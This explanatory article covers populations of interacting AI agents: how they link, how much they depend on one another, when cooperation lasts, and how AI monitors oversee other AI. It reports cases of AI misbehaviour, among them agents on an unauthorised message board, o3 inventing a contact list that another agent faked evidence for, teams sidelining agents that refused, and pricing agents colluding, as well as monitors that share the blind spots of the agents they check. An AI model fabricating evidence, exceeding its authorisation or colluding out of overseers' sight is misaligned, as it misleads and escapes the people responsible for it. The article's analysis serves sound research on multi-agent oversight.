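# Interdependent AI Systems and AI Systems That Monitor Other AI Systems

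## AI populations, the links within them, and what monitoring means

Interdependent AI systems are AI systems that use one another's outputs, run on the same models or computing infrastructure, or check one another's work. Companies now run such systems in groups, where one system splits up a job, others do the parts and another reviews the result. These groups can be large. The Washington Examiner reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). People cannot read that much in real time. One proposal is for AI systems to watch one another and keep one another in check. Whether that works depends a good deal on how the systems connect and who has authority over them.

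### Agents, models, instances and operators

A model here means a large language model, which is a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, then repeats the steps. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, converts the model's text into actions such as running a program or sending an email, and feeds the results back as new text. The harness can also pause the loop at set points until a person approves the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this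 sense, because it has no such loop.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened. A thousand agents may be one model running a thousand times. These agents share parameters, so they have much the same habits and blind spots, but each works only from the information it has, and two instances with different instructions can easily work against each other. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw can repeat identically across such a population, which has no real parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. Copying also changes what it means to stop an agent, because ending one instance need not end the others, as *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes.

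The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it. Finding the operator after something has gone wrong can be hard, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates with an invented case. A household's AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection, starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

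Arbel and colleagues argue that whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or eighteen depends on the purpose of the count. Holding a person liable requires what they call thin identity, which ties each action to a human being. Deterring the AI systems themselves requires thick identity, which sorts them into lasting units by the goals they pursue. A penalty on one copy deters nothing if the copies are indifferent to which of them succeeds. Reid and colleagues use a simpler rule and count every running instance as a separate agent. This suits questions about how messages and errors spread, since each instance can separately receive, misread and pass on a message.

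### A population as a graph

A population is a set of agents that can affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. A graph can represent the population, with agents as nodes and arrows between them as links. An arrow from A to B means that A can change what B does or what information B has. The arrow can stand for almost any channel, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both agents use.

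An insurer might handle claims with four agents. A reader agent receives what the customer sends, such as an email and photographs, and fills in a record with the policy number, the date of the incident and the amount claimed. An assessor agent compares the record with the policy and decides what the insurer owes. A payment agent sends the money. A monitor agent reads the logs of the other three and reports anything odd to a human claims manager.

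| Link | What it carries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to assessor | An output | The completed claim record |
| Assessor to payment agent | An instruction | "Pay 250 dollars on this claim" |
| Reader, assessor and payment agent, through the claim file | A shared resource | Each can read and change the same file |
| Monitor to the other three | Scrutiny | The monitor examines their logs |

Even a graph this small can show how an error could spread indirectly. If the claim file did not exist, no arrow would run from the reader to the payment agent, but a wrong amount in the record could still reach the payment agent through the assessor. An error can spread from one agent to another if a path exists between them, and the number of possible paths grows quickly as agents are added. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows, which makes 12 for the insurer's four agents and 1,438,800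 for a population of 1,200. A shared resource creates many links at once, because a file that every agent can read and write connects every pair of them, even if no agent ever sends a message.

Agents can also share something without passing anything to each other. If all four of the insurer's agents run on one model, a defect in that model can affect all four at once. A full drawing therefore needs extra nodes for the shared models and services. The term "ecosystem" covers the population together with the models, infrastructure and rules that its members share. Dependence is how much worse one system performs when another fails or disappears. The drawing doesn't show this, so it has to be measured separately.

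The insurer in the example is invented, but similar pipelines exist. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Seven agents divide the work. A planner starts the process and a "cyber" agent handles data security. Four others check the customer's cover, confirm that there was bad weather, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then reviews the process and summarises all the decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Allianz says the agents take less than five minutes. Some automated lines of business don't have a person make that final decision. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet-insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, though not necessarily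 by agents.

### Monitoring, policing and oversight

Monitoring, policing and oversight are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. In monitoring, an AI system examines another system's behaviour and reports on it. Policing is monitoring plus a sanction, such as blocking the offender's action, reporting the offender to someone with power over it, or excluding it from the group. Oversight is people's ability to know what AI systems are doing and to correct or stop them.

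In the claims pipeline, the monitor might detect that the assessor has approved forty near-identical claims in an hour. Sending the claims manager a warning is monitoring, and having the power to freeze the payments is policing. There is oversight only if the manager can understand the warning and has the authority and time to act on it. Accurate reports that nobody reads provide no oversight. If the monitor freezes payments for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the insurer has more policing and less oversight than before. Oversight can also depend closely on monitoring. At Allianz, the employee makes the final decision from the audit agent's summary, so a mistake in the summary can become the employee's mistake.

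People can also see a problem without being able to correct it. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching. People saw what was happening and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the search continued until someone stepped in and ended it. The Village banned o3 much later, after months of similar inventions.

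That ban was a sanction, but researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of punishing an AI system. Reid and colleagues think that the usual deterrents, dismissal and liability, do not carry over to agents, partly because an agent's identity is short-lived. Arbel and colleagues think that a penalty can work on any system that pursues goals and adjusts to obstacles, as long as it is applied to the right unit. Exclusion is useful on either view because it removes the agent from the group even if it has no deterrent effect. However, a ban from one platform does not stop the same model from running elsewhere.

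### Who governs the whole

A monitor can examine only what someone has given it access to, and that access depends on whose agents a link connects. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents in each setting share.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent. In the insurer's pipeline, for example, the insurer writes the instructions, keeps all the logs and can switch off any part.

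In **federated governance**, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. The pipeline would enter this setting if its assessor began exchanging fraud warnings with other insurers' agents under a joint agreement. The insurer's monitor could then look inside another company's agent only if the agreement provided for it. Reid and colleagues give a roughly similar real example, a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank-messaging network, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping customer data to themselves.

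In **open environments**, no one governs the whole system. An agent meets others whose operators, instructions and abilities it cannot establish beforehand, and the monitor has little evidence beyond incoming messages. The available controls, and who can apply them, differ between settings.

Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a setting by deciding where to deploy. Their warning about customers suggests that it can also enter one without anyone noticing. An insurer may build a system to read claims from human customers and regard that system as wholly its own. But when a customer's AI assistant files the claim, an agent that the insurer does not control joins the population.

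The boundaries can also fall within a single company. Reid and colleagues allow "organisation" to mean a division or a team, and *Worse Together* (2026) gives some reason to draw boundaries between individual users as well. Its experiments indicate that giving each user a separate agent can by itself create coordination problems, because the agents may serve people with different or competing goals while sharing resources, such as a queue for merging changes into shared code.

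It is still uncertain how common linked populations of AI agents are. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately connected agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools in which a lead agent starts several workers. Many customer-facing systems had only one agent active at a time. But agents working for different employees could already encounter each other through documents, calendars and code, so populations may well form before anyone decides to build one.

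### Why safe agents need not make a safe system

The Gradient Institute (2025) wrote in an earlier report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The claims pipeline can fail without any agent misbehaving. Suppose the reader is allowed to fill in a missing date with the most likely one, and its guesses are nearly always right in testing. The assessor is instructed to treat the dates in the record as established, and the payment agent pays whatever the assessor approves. After a storm, a customer sends undated photographs of damage from the previous winter. The reader enters the date of the storm, the policy covers storms, and the insurer pays. Each agent did what its own test rewarded. The fault was in the link between the reader and the assessor, because nothing marked the date as a guess.

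Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) state in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour in the whole, so the whole has to be judged against its own purpose. The best direct test comes from Anthropic. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same 12 tasks, once as a single agent and once as a team with separate roles. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal in a situation where US regulators had taken action against a real company. The other two asked for software, such as a rule for deciding cheaply which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less well.

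The links between agents are part of the explanation. When some agents on a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the refusals didn't affect the result. A single agent's refusal would have ended the job. Refusals explain only part of the gap, though. The single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and still scored 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. They also found that some agents working on a narrow piece of the problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole.

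These results call for caution because the scenarios deliberately set profit against ethics, the figures come from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and an AI judge did most of the scoring, though human raters found the same gap in a sample of 74 proposals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which surveys this and similar studies, adds that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Still, the studies give good reason to doubt that testing an agent alone predicts how it will behave in a team.

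Other experiments leave the agents as they are and change only the connections. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with safety training exchanged internal numerical states through learned links instead of exchanging text. The system's responses to harmful requests changed substantially, even when the training of the links had involved nothing malicious. Further training of the links alone, this time with safety as an objective, reduced the harmful responses. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that outcomes also changed dramatically when agents with identical standards took their turns in a different order.

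That position paper also argues that safety depends on the pattern of links and not on the alignment of the models. This claim seems too strong. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

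## When AI systems depend on one another

An operator can measure how much agent A depends on agent B by running the same tasks with and without B and comparing the results.

### Measuring dependence

Suppose that A succeeds at a share *s* of its tasks when B is present and at a share *s*₀ when B is gone. A's dependence on B is the share of A's success that disappears with B:

*D* = (*s* − *s*₀) / *s*

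A coding agent might solve 80% of its tasks when a reviewer agent checks its work and 60% when it works alone. Without the reviewer, it loses 20 of 80 percentage points, so its dependence on the reviewer is 20/80, or 0.25. A score of 0 would mean that the reviewer makes no difference, and a score of 1 would mean that the coding agent would solve no tasks without it.

Scores can also be negative, because some agents make their team perform worse. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, removed agents from small teams and ran the tasks again. On WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, removing the least helpful agent raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut the amount of text the models processed by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set of research tasks, removing even one agent made the results worse.

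The score depends on what replaces B and on how B fails. The table continues the example with invented numbers.

| What happens to the reviewer | Coding agent's success rate | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|
| It works normally | 80% | 0 |
| The operator removes it | 60% | 0.25 |
| The operator removes it and a backup takes over | 76% | 0.05 |
| It stays but approves everything | 50% | 0.375 |

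A backup reviewer that is nearly as good lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.05, because the coding agent still benefits from review but no longer needs that particular reviewer.

Substitutes can also hide a dependence. If a coding agent has two identical reviewers, removing either one changes nothing, so each scores 0, but removing both cuts the agent's success by a quarter. Lu and colleagues found this on WorkBench, where two agents had the same job of handling customer records and email. The second added nothing, and testing one agent at a time made most of the team seem to contribute almost nothing. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Whichever reviewer joins first adds 20 points and the other adds none, so each gets credit for 10. This divides credit fairly, but an operator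 preparing for an outage should still test what happens when both reviewers fail.

The last row of the table shows why removal and corruption need separate tests. When a reviewer disappears, the coding agent or its operator may notice and check the work more carefully. A reviewer that approves everything gives no such warning, and the coding agent may hand over work that it would otherwise have tested itself. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that deleting an agent changes what every later agent receives, so the test measures the effect of the agent's presence, not of any one message. To measure the effect of a single bad message, a tester has to change that message and leave the agent in place.

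Lu and colleagues also found that changing agents' models and removing agents can have opposite effects. In a team of medical agents, giving three of them a different model raised the team's score on an ethics test by 4 percentage points without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

Lu and colleagues asked a language model to predict what would happen without a given agent, which takes less compute than running the team without it. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, the predictions disagreed with the real runs in 30–52% of cases. Most of the errors were predictions of success where the team failed, so an operator who relied on them would underestimate how much the team depends on the agent.

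### What agents need from one another

**Outputs.** In the simplest kind of dependence, an agent relies on work that another agent supplies. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a team that answers questions from public data. One agent clarifies the question, one finds the data, one analyses it and one writes the report, while an orchestrator agent assigns their work. The researchers removed one agent at a time and let the orchestrator do the missing agent's work. Judges then compared the reports without knowing which version of the team had produced them. Across five models, the team without its analysis agent lost 76–100% of the comparisons, and the team without its data-finding agent lost 79.5–98%. These results show that the orchestrator was a poor substitute for either agent, but they don't measure how much the team depended on each one, since a report can lose a comparison by being only slightly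 worse.

Activity logs provide a measure that requires fewer resources. *Teams without teams* (2026) measures the share of actions that build on someone else's contribution. If 8 of an agent team's 20 edits to a file extend another agent's edits, the share is 0.4. This share measures how much agents use one another's work, but they may not need that work, because an agent may build on a paragraph it could easily have written itself.

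**Infrastructure.** Agents can also depend on a shared service. Reid and colleagues found that companies can now buy agents through hosted platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents, so if a platform fails, agents at unrelated companies may all stop working at the same time. If an agent can't switch to another model, its dependence on its current model is 1. If it can switch, the loss depends partly on how soon it does so. For example, in a 24-hour outage, an agent that switches after 36 minutes loses 2.5% of its working time.

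The backup may also perform worse than the model it replaces. Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, in teams of agents that solve programming problems. Switching four agents lowered the success rate from about 64% to 57.75%. On WorkBench, switching one to three agents raised the success rate by 1.5–6.5 percentage points, but the teams processed 19–73% more text.

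Agents can also deplete a resource they share. Darius and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which groups of agents draw on a common resource that collapses if they take too much. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource going less than 54% of the time. These were older models such as GPT-4o, so the figure may be out of date.

**Judgement.** Some agents rely on another agent to decide whether something is true, safe or good enough. The AI Village agents that spent four days looking for a nonexistent list were relying on other agents' apparent confirmation that it existed. In the medical team that Lu and colleagues studied, a safety reviewer checked the other agents' advice. Replacing the reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 but diagnostic accuracy by only 0.01, so an operator who measured accuracy alone would have concluded that the choice of reviewer hardly mattered.

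**Training.** A model can also learn from text that other models wrote. Darius and colleagues warn that if AI systems supply one another's training data, errors may build up until all the systems get worse. They present this as a possible scenario and do not claim to have observed it.

The removal test can miss this kind of dependence completely. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite the instructions of agents running on GPT-5.4, and on WorkBench new instructions for one to three agents raised the success rate by 10.5–15 points. Once GPT-5.5 had finished, an operator could have switched it off without losing any of the improvement. The agents' performance should instead be compared with how they would have performed if GPT-5.5 had never helped them. The same measurement problem arises with training, which changes an agent's parameters rather than its instructions.

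### One-way dependence, mutual dependence and similarity

In the insurer's pipeline, the assessor can do little without the reader's records, but the reader can fill in records without the assessor. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) takes patterns of dependence that the organisation theorist James Thompson identified in companies and applies them to AI agents. In pooled work, agents do separate parts of a job and the results are simply added together. In sequential work, each agent's output goes to the next, as in the pipeline. In reciprocal work, the links form a loop, so what an agent does can change its own next step.

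The pipeline would contain a loop if the assessor sent doubtful records back to the reader for correction. That would make mutual dependence possible but wouldn't prove it. To test for it, the operator would still have to remove each agent in turn, and the two scores could be very different.

The difference between them matters because dependence gives power to the agent that others need. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) describes a program in which agents choose partners on this basis, and illustrates it with an imaginary research laboratory. A telecommunications expert needs a signal-processing expert to review a paper, and the signal-processing expert needs a telecommunications review, so they can trade. Another researcher needs help with typesetting, which both experts could provide, but has nothing that either of them wants. A junior colleague can also do the typesetting, and wants to write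 the same paper but has no plan for it, so the researcher and the junior colleague have a reason to work together. Because three people can do the typesetting, none of them has much power over the researcher.

Sichman uses "mutual" only for agents that need each other for the same goal, and calls the trade between the two experts "reciprocal". In a trade, one agent can accept help and then fail to return it, whereas an agent that shares its partner's goal has a reason to finish the job.

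Two agents can also behave alike without depending on each other. If two insurers run their assessors on the same model, both assessors may accept the same forged receipt. Removing one would leave the other's results unchanged, so the dependence between them is 0, although each depends on the model. Darius and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe "strong coupling", in which agents go along with others' harmful actions because they trust them, rather than because they independently reached the same decision. An operator can distinguish dependence from similarity by changing one agent's answer and seeing whether the other's changes. Similarity still matters for monitors, which may miss the same errors as the agents they check.

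### Mutualism and its limits

People often describe linked AI systems as an ecosystem, and ecology has terms for dependence. Mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, is obligate for a species that cannot survive without its partner and facultative for one that can. Figs and fig wasps are both obligate partners, because the figs need the wasps for pollination and the wasps need the figs to reproduce. On a scale of dependence from 0 to 1, an obligate partner is at 1 and a facultative partner is between 0 and 1. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) draws a similar distinction for software agents, between needing another agent and merely being better off relying on it.

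The coding agent, with its score of 0.25, is a facultative (optional) partner. Lu and colleagues found that teams with an orchestrator achieved little or nothing without it, which puts them closer to obligate (necessary) dependence.

Humans and AI could need each other and still not both benefit from their relationship. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines this possibility using a model in which the two sides bargain over resources. The AI produces its full output if humans cooperate and a fraction θ of it if they don't, so its dependence on humans is 1 − θ. An AI that cares only about its own output will give up at most that share of the resources to keep their cooperation. For example, if its dependence is 0.25, humans can get at most a quarter of the resources. If they need more than that to be as well off as they were before AI, the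 relationship can no longer benefit both sides.

A partner's position weakens further when others can replace it. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each group gets only what it would have had without an agreement, however badly the AI needs the supply. A partner can also become unnecessary. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which normally help supply a cell's energy, after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them dispensable. A coding agent could stop needing a reviewer much faster, with the release of a model that checks its own work well enough.

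This reasoning also applies to AI systems with different operators, which may well bargain over what each provides. It applies less well to two agents with the same operator, who can keep or delete either one regardless of what the agents need from each other.

### May's stability limit

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May showed that more links between species do not necessarily make an ecological community more stable. Ecologists had long assumed they did, because the other species would have more ways to adjust if one disappeared. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) presents May's model as a counterexample to this reasoning, not as a description of real ecosystems.

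The model starts with *S* species whose numbers have settled at an equilibrium. Each species, if left to itself, would recover from a small disturbance at a rate of 1. May then linked the species at random. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, called the connectance, and the strength of the effect is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Together these numbers form a matrix, and its eigenvalues give the rates at which disturbances grow or die away. The community is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. In a large community the eigenvalues fill a circle centred on −1 with a radius of σ√(*SC*), so the community is almost certainly stable if

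σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(*SC*) is greater than 1.

With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, about 10 others affect each species, and σ must stay below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 200 species at the same connectance, about 20 others affect each one, and the limit drops to about 0.22. Halving the connectance to 0.05 would keep the limit for 200 species at about 0.32, because the limit depends on the number of links per species, not on the number of species alone.

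The arrangement of the links also affects stability. May compared two kinds of 12-species community with about the same number of links and the same interaction strength. Communities with a connectance of 15% across all 12 species were almost never stable. When the species were split into three separate blocks of four, with a connectance of 45% within each block, 35% of the communities were stable.

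Later critics objected that real food webs are not random. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) reviews decades of arguments that realistic structure makes communities more stable. Allesina and Tang (2012) extended May's method to predators and prey, whose effects on each other have opposite signs because more prey means more predators, but more predators means fewer prey. In Thorne's version of their result, the condition becomes σ√(*SC*)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair. If ρ is −0.5, the limit on σ for 100 species doubles to about 0.63. If the effects in each pair tend to have the same sign, ρ is positive and the limit falls. This is a reason for caution about mutual dependence, because two agents that reinforce each other's successes may also reinforce each other's mistakes.

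Thorne asks which structures stay stable as systems grow, rather than whether large systems become unstable. The method can estimate how quickly a particular network would recover, without assuming that its links are random. May's result still describes what tends to happen in networks without such structures.

### What fails to carry over to AI

May later helped to model systemic risk in banking, as *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities* mentions, so there is precedent for applying these ideas to systems people have designed. But AI populations do not fit the assumptions behind the 1972 result well. *Complex systems in ecology* (Akjouj et al., 2024) identifies two of these assumptions, that the species are at an equilibrium and that their interactions are complex enough to treat as random.

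A claims pipeline has no obvious equilibrium, because its workload jumps after a storm and its operator may change the model overnight. Its links aren't random either, since someone chose them. In one layout that Lu and colleagues tested, an orchestrator exchanges messages with every worker, but the workers don't contact one another. With five workers, this uses 10 of the 30 possible one-way links. A layout in which all six agents talk to one another uses all 30. If the links were equally strong, May's criterion would favour the layout with fewer of them. But removing that layout's orchestrator can halt the whole team, which a count of links doesn't show.

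Jacquet et al. (2016) point out that the criterion concerns small disturbances. It doesn't guarantee recovery from large ones, such as the removal of an agent, and even a small disturbance may grow before it fades. An operator still needs the removal test to learn what happens when an agent disappears.

Agents and species also recover differently. Every species in May's model returns to its usual numbers on its own, but an agent has no such tendency unless someone builds one in. Reid and colleagues suggest, for example, saving the state of a long task at intervals so that the operator can go back to the last good version. An operator can also restart a deleted agent from a copy, which isn't possible with an extinct species.

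However, copying a model can also make the combined effect of its instances larger. May's result treats the strength of each interaction as an independent random number, so some of the effects on a species cancel out. Ten independent effects of typical size σ add up to only about 3.2σ. But ten instances of one model may all respond to the same message in the same way, in which case their effects would add up to 10σ.

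## How lasting associations form among AI agents

An association among AI agents is a pattern of cooperation that persists because its members keep choosing it, or because something holds them to it. Ten copies of one model that all respond to a message in the same way can look like an organised group, even if they have never had any contact. The test that separates dependence from similarity can also distinguish an association from a set of similar agents. If one agent changes its behaviour, members of an association will respond, for example by withdrawing their help, while agents that are merely similar will carry on as before.

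### Why cooperation can last

The standard model of lasting cooperation is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents play a series of rounds, and in each round, each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent always scores more by defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

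Repetition can change this, because a partner can punish a defection later. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every round after that. Whether this threat deters defection depends on δ, which is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. One can also read δ as the chance of another round.

An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well if

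3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

This assumes that the partner always notices. Let *q* be the chance that it notices a defection. Defecting once gains 2 points now. If the partner notices, the defector then loses 2 points in every later round, a total of 2δ/(1 − δ), and if the partner doesn't notice, the defector loses nothing. Cooperation pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

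*q* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

If the partner notices a defection only half the time, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The threshold is the same for an agent that plans to keep defecting until its partner notices.

| Chance that the partner notices a defection | Lowest weight on the future that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds, if δ is the chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
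| 100% | 1/2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2/3 | 3 |
| 25% | 4/5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10/11 | 11 |

False alarms also make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose a defection triggers the punishment half the time, but a mistake triggers it in 10% of the rounds in which both agents cooperated. The threshold then rises to about 0.77, and cooperation ends after ten rounds on average even if neither agent defects. Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) lists it among the strategies that can keep cooperation stable.

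The calculation is the same whether or not the cooperation is good for anyone else. Two shops' pricing agents might settle on keeping prices high, in which case cooperating means sticking to the high price and defecting means undercutting it. If δ is 0.6, the arrangement holds when each agent always notices undercutting, but collapses when each notices it only half the time. A public record of all prices would help customers compare shops, but it would also help the agents keep prices up. Better mutual monitoring therefore stabilises collusion as well as beneficial cooperation. The effect depends on who receives the information, because a monitor that reports only to people leaves *q* unchanged. The calculation also assumes that agents will carry out the punishment, although the punisher loses points too.

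Language models do not need the threat of punishment to cooperate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes them as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) ran a tournament in which agents met repeatedly, competed in groups, or did both. The combination could raise cooperation even in one-off encounters, though the effect varied between models. Since nobody can punish a defection after a one-off encounter, some of this cooperation probably comes from habits the models learned in training. A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of a lasting association. A better test would be to hide defections or shorten the game and see whether cooperation falls.

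### Partner choice and reputation

An agent that can choose its partners can punish a defector by leaving. How well this deters defection depends on what the defector can get elsewhere. If it gets *u* points a round after its partner leaves, *u* replaces the 1 in the first calculation and the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − *u*). A defector that nobody else will work with gets 0, and the threshold drops to 0.4. If it can get 2 points a round elsewhere, the threshold is 2/3. If it immediately finds a new partner that cooperates, it gets 3 and the threshold is 1, so the threat of leaving does not deter it.

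Simulations support the idea that choosing partners helps agents cooperate. In *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025), simple learning programs cooperated more when they could learn whom to link with, and also when they could learn whom to drop. The benefit was clearest when they could change partners with few restrictions. These programs are far simpler than language models, and *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model agents could cooperate, but their cooperation was fragile.

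Reputation makes it harder for a defector to find a new partner, because strangers learn what it did. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which an agent helps those that have helped it, from indirect reciprocity, in which it helps those that have helped others. Under a simple rule for judging others, any agent that refuses to help gets a worse reputation, even if it refused a known cheat. A subtler rule also considers the reputation of the agent that asked for help, so an agent can refuse a cheat without hurting its own reputation.

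Agents can pass on such judgements as gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises an experiment in which self-interested language-model agents played repeated games of giving and wrote freely about one another. Gossip could sustain cooperation when each agent read the others' messages before deciding. The paper also cites Hilbe and colleagues (2018), who found that some of the best-known reputation rules become unstable when agents have different information about what happened, because one agent may see a justified refusal where another sees a defection.

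Reputation also requires a lasting identity, and an agent's identity can be short-lived. If reputation is tied to the agent's name, a new copy under another name does not inherit it. If it is tied to the model, one copy's bad behavior damages the reputation of every other copy, including those with different instructions and operators.

### Conventions

Some cooperation, such as following a convention, needs no punishment because nobody gains by breaking it. A convention, like driving on the left, is a pattern that everyone in a group expects, although another would have worked equally well. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models can develop conventions without anyone in charge.

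One experiment tested four language models in groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. An agent could see its own last five games, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. At first most pairs failed to match. By round 15, groups running on three of the four models had settled on a single letter. The oldest model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

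The groups that chose from the whole alphabet always settled on "A". That result shows only similar behaviour, because nearly every agent chose "A" before it had interacted with any others. When groups of the same model chose from a ten-letter list without "A", different groups settled on different letters. An agent couldn't have predicted which letter its group would settle on, so it must have adjusted to the others.

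The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. When Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance, so testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed the group's preference. Agents nearly always repeated their letter after matching their partner and switched after failing to match. The preference for M appeared after two failures in a row. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, whereas agents that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, the overall share choosing M had reached 56%, and later games reinforced the lead.

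Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed varied with the model and the letter. In one case a single agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough, while in another it took 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without outside pressure. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but there is little reason to assume that a convention among agents will be hard to overturn.

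Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, argue instead that the models recognised a well-known game and reproduced what they had read about it in training. Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that every model they asked took it to be a two-player game. The best-known strategy for two players is to stick with the first letter that works, but if every pair had done that, the group would have stayed divided. Memorisation also wouldn't explain why a few stubborn agents could change the result.

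The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since no training text could contain the answer for a particular group, but a model could easily have learned from text to repeat a successful choice. Either way, the agents responded to one another, so the result was more than similarity. The association was still very limited. Each agent kept to the letter because the others did, but it couldn't identify its partners and had no reason to prefer one to another.

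Conventions can also spread by direct copying. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent on the unauthorised message board adopted another's idea of a personal mailbox seven minutes after seeing it.

### Copies that reason alike

Copies of one model may be able to coordinate without past interactions or messages. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. If the copy is certain to reason in the same way, either both cooperate and each get a payoff of 3, or both defect and each get 1. The agent should therefore cooperate. Game theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

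The usual objection is that the agent's choice has no effect on its copy, and that the agent gets more by defecting whatever the copy has decided. The disagreement is about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. If it should, cooperating can be better even when the copy might choose differently. Let *c* be the chance that both make the same choice. Cooperating then gives 3*c* points on average and defecting gives *c* + 5(1 − *c*), so cooperating is better if *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

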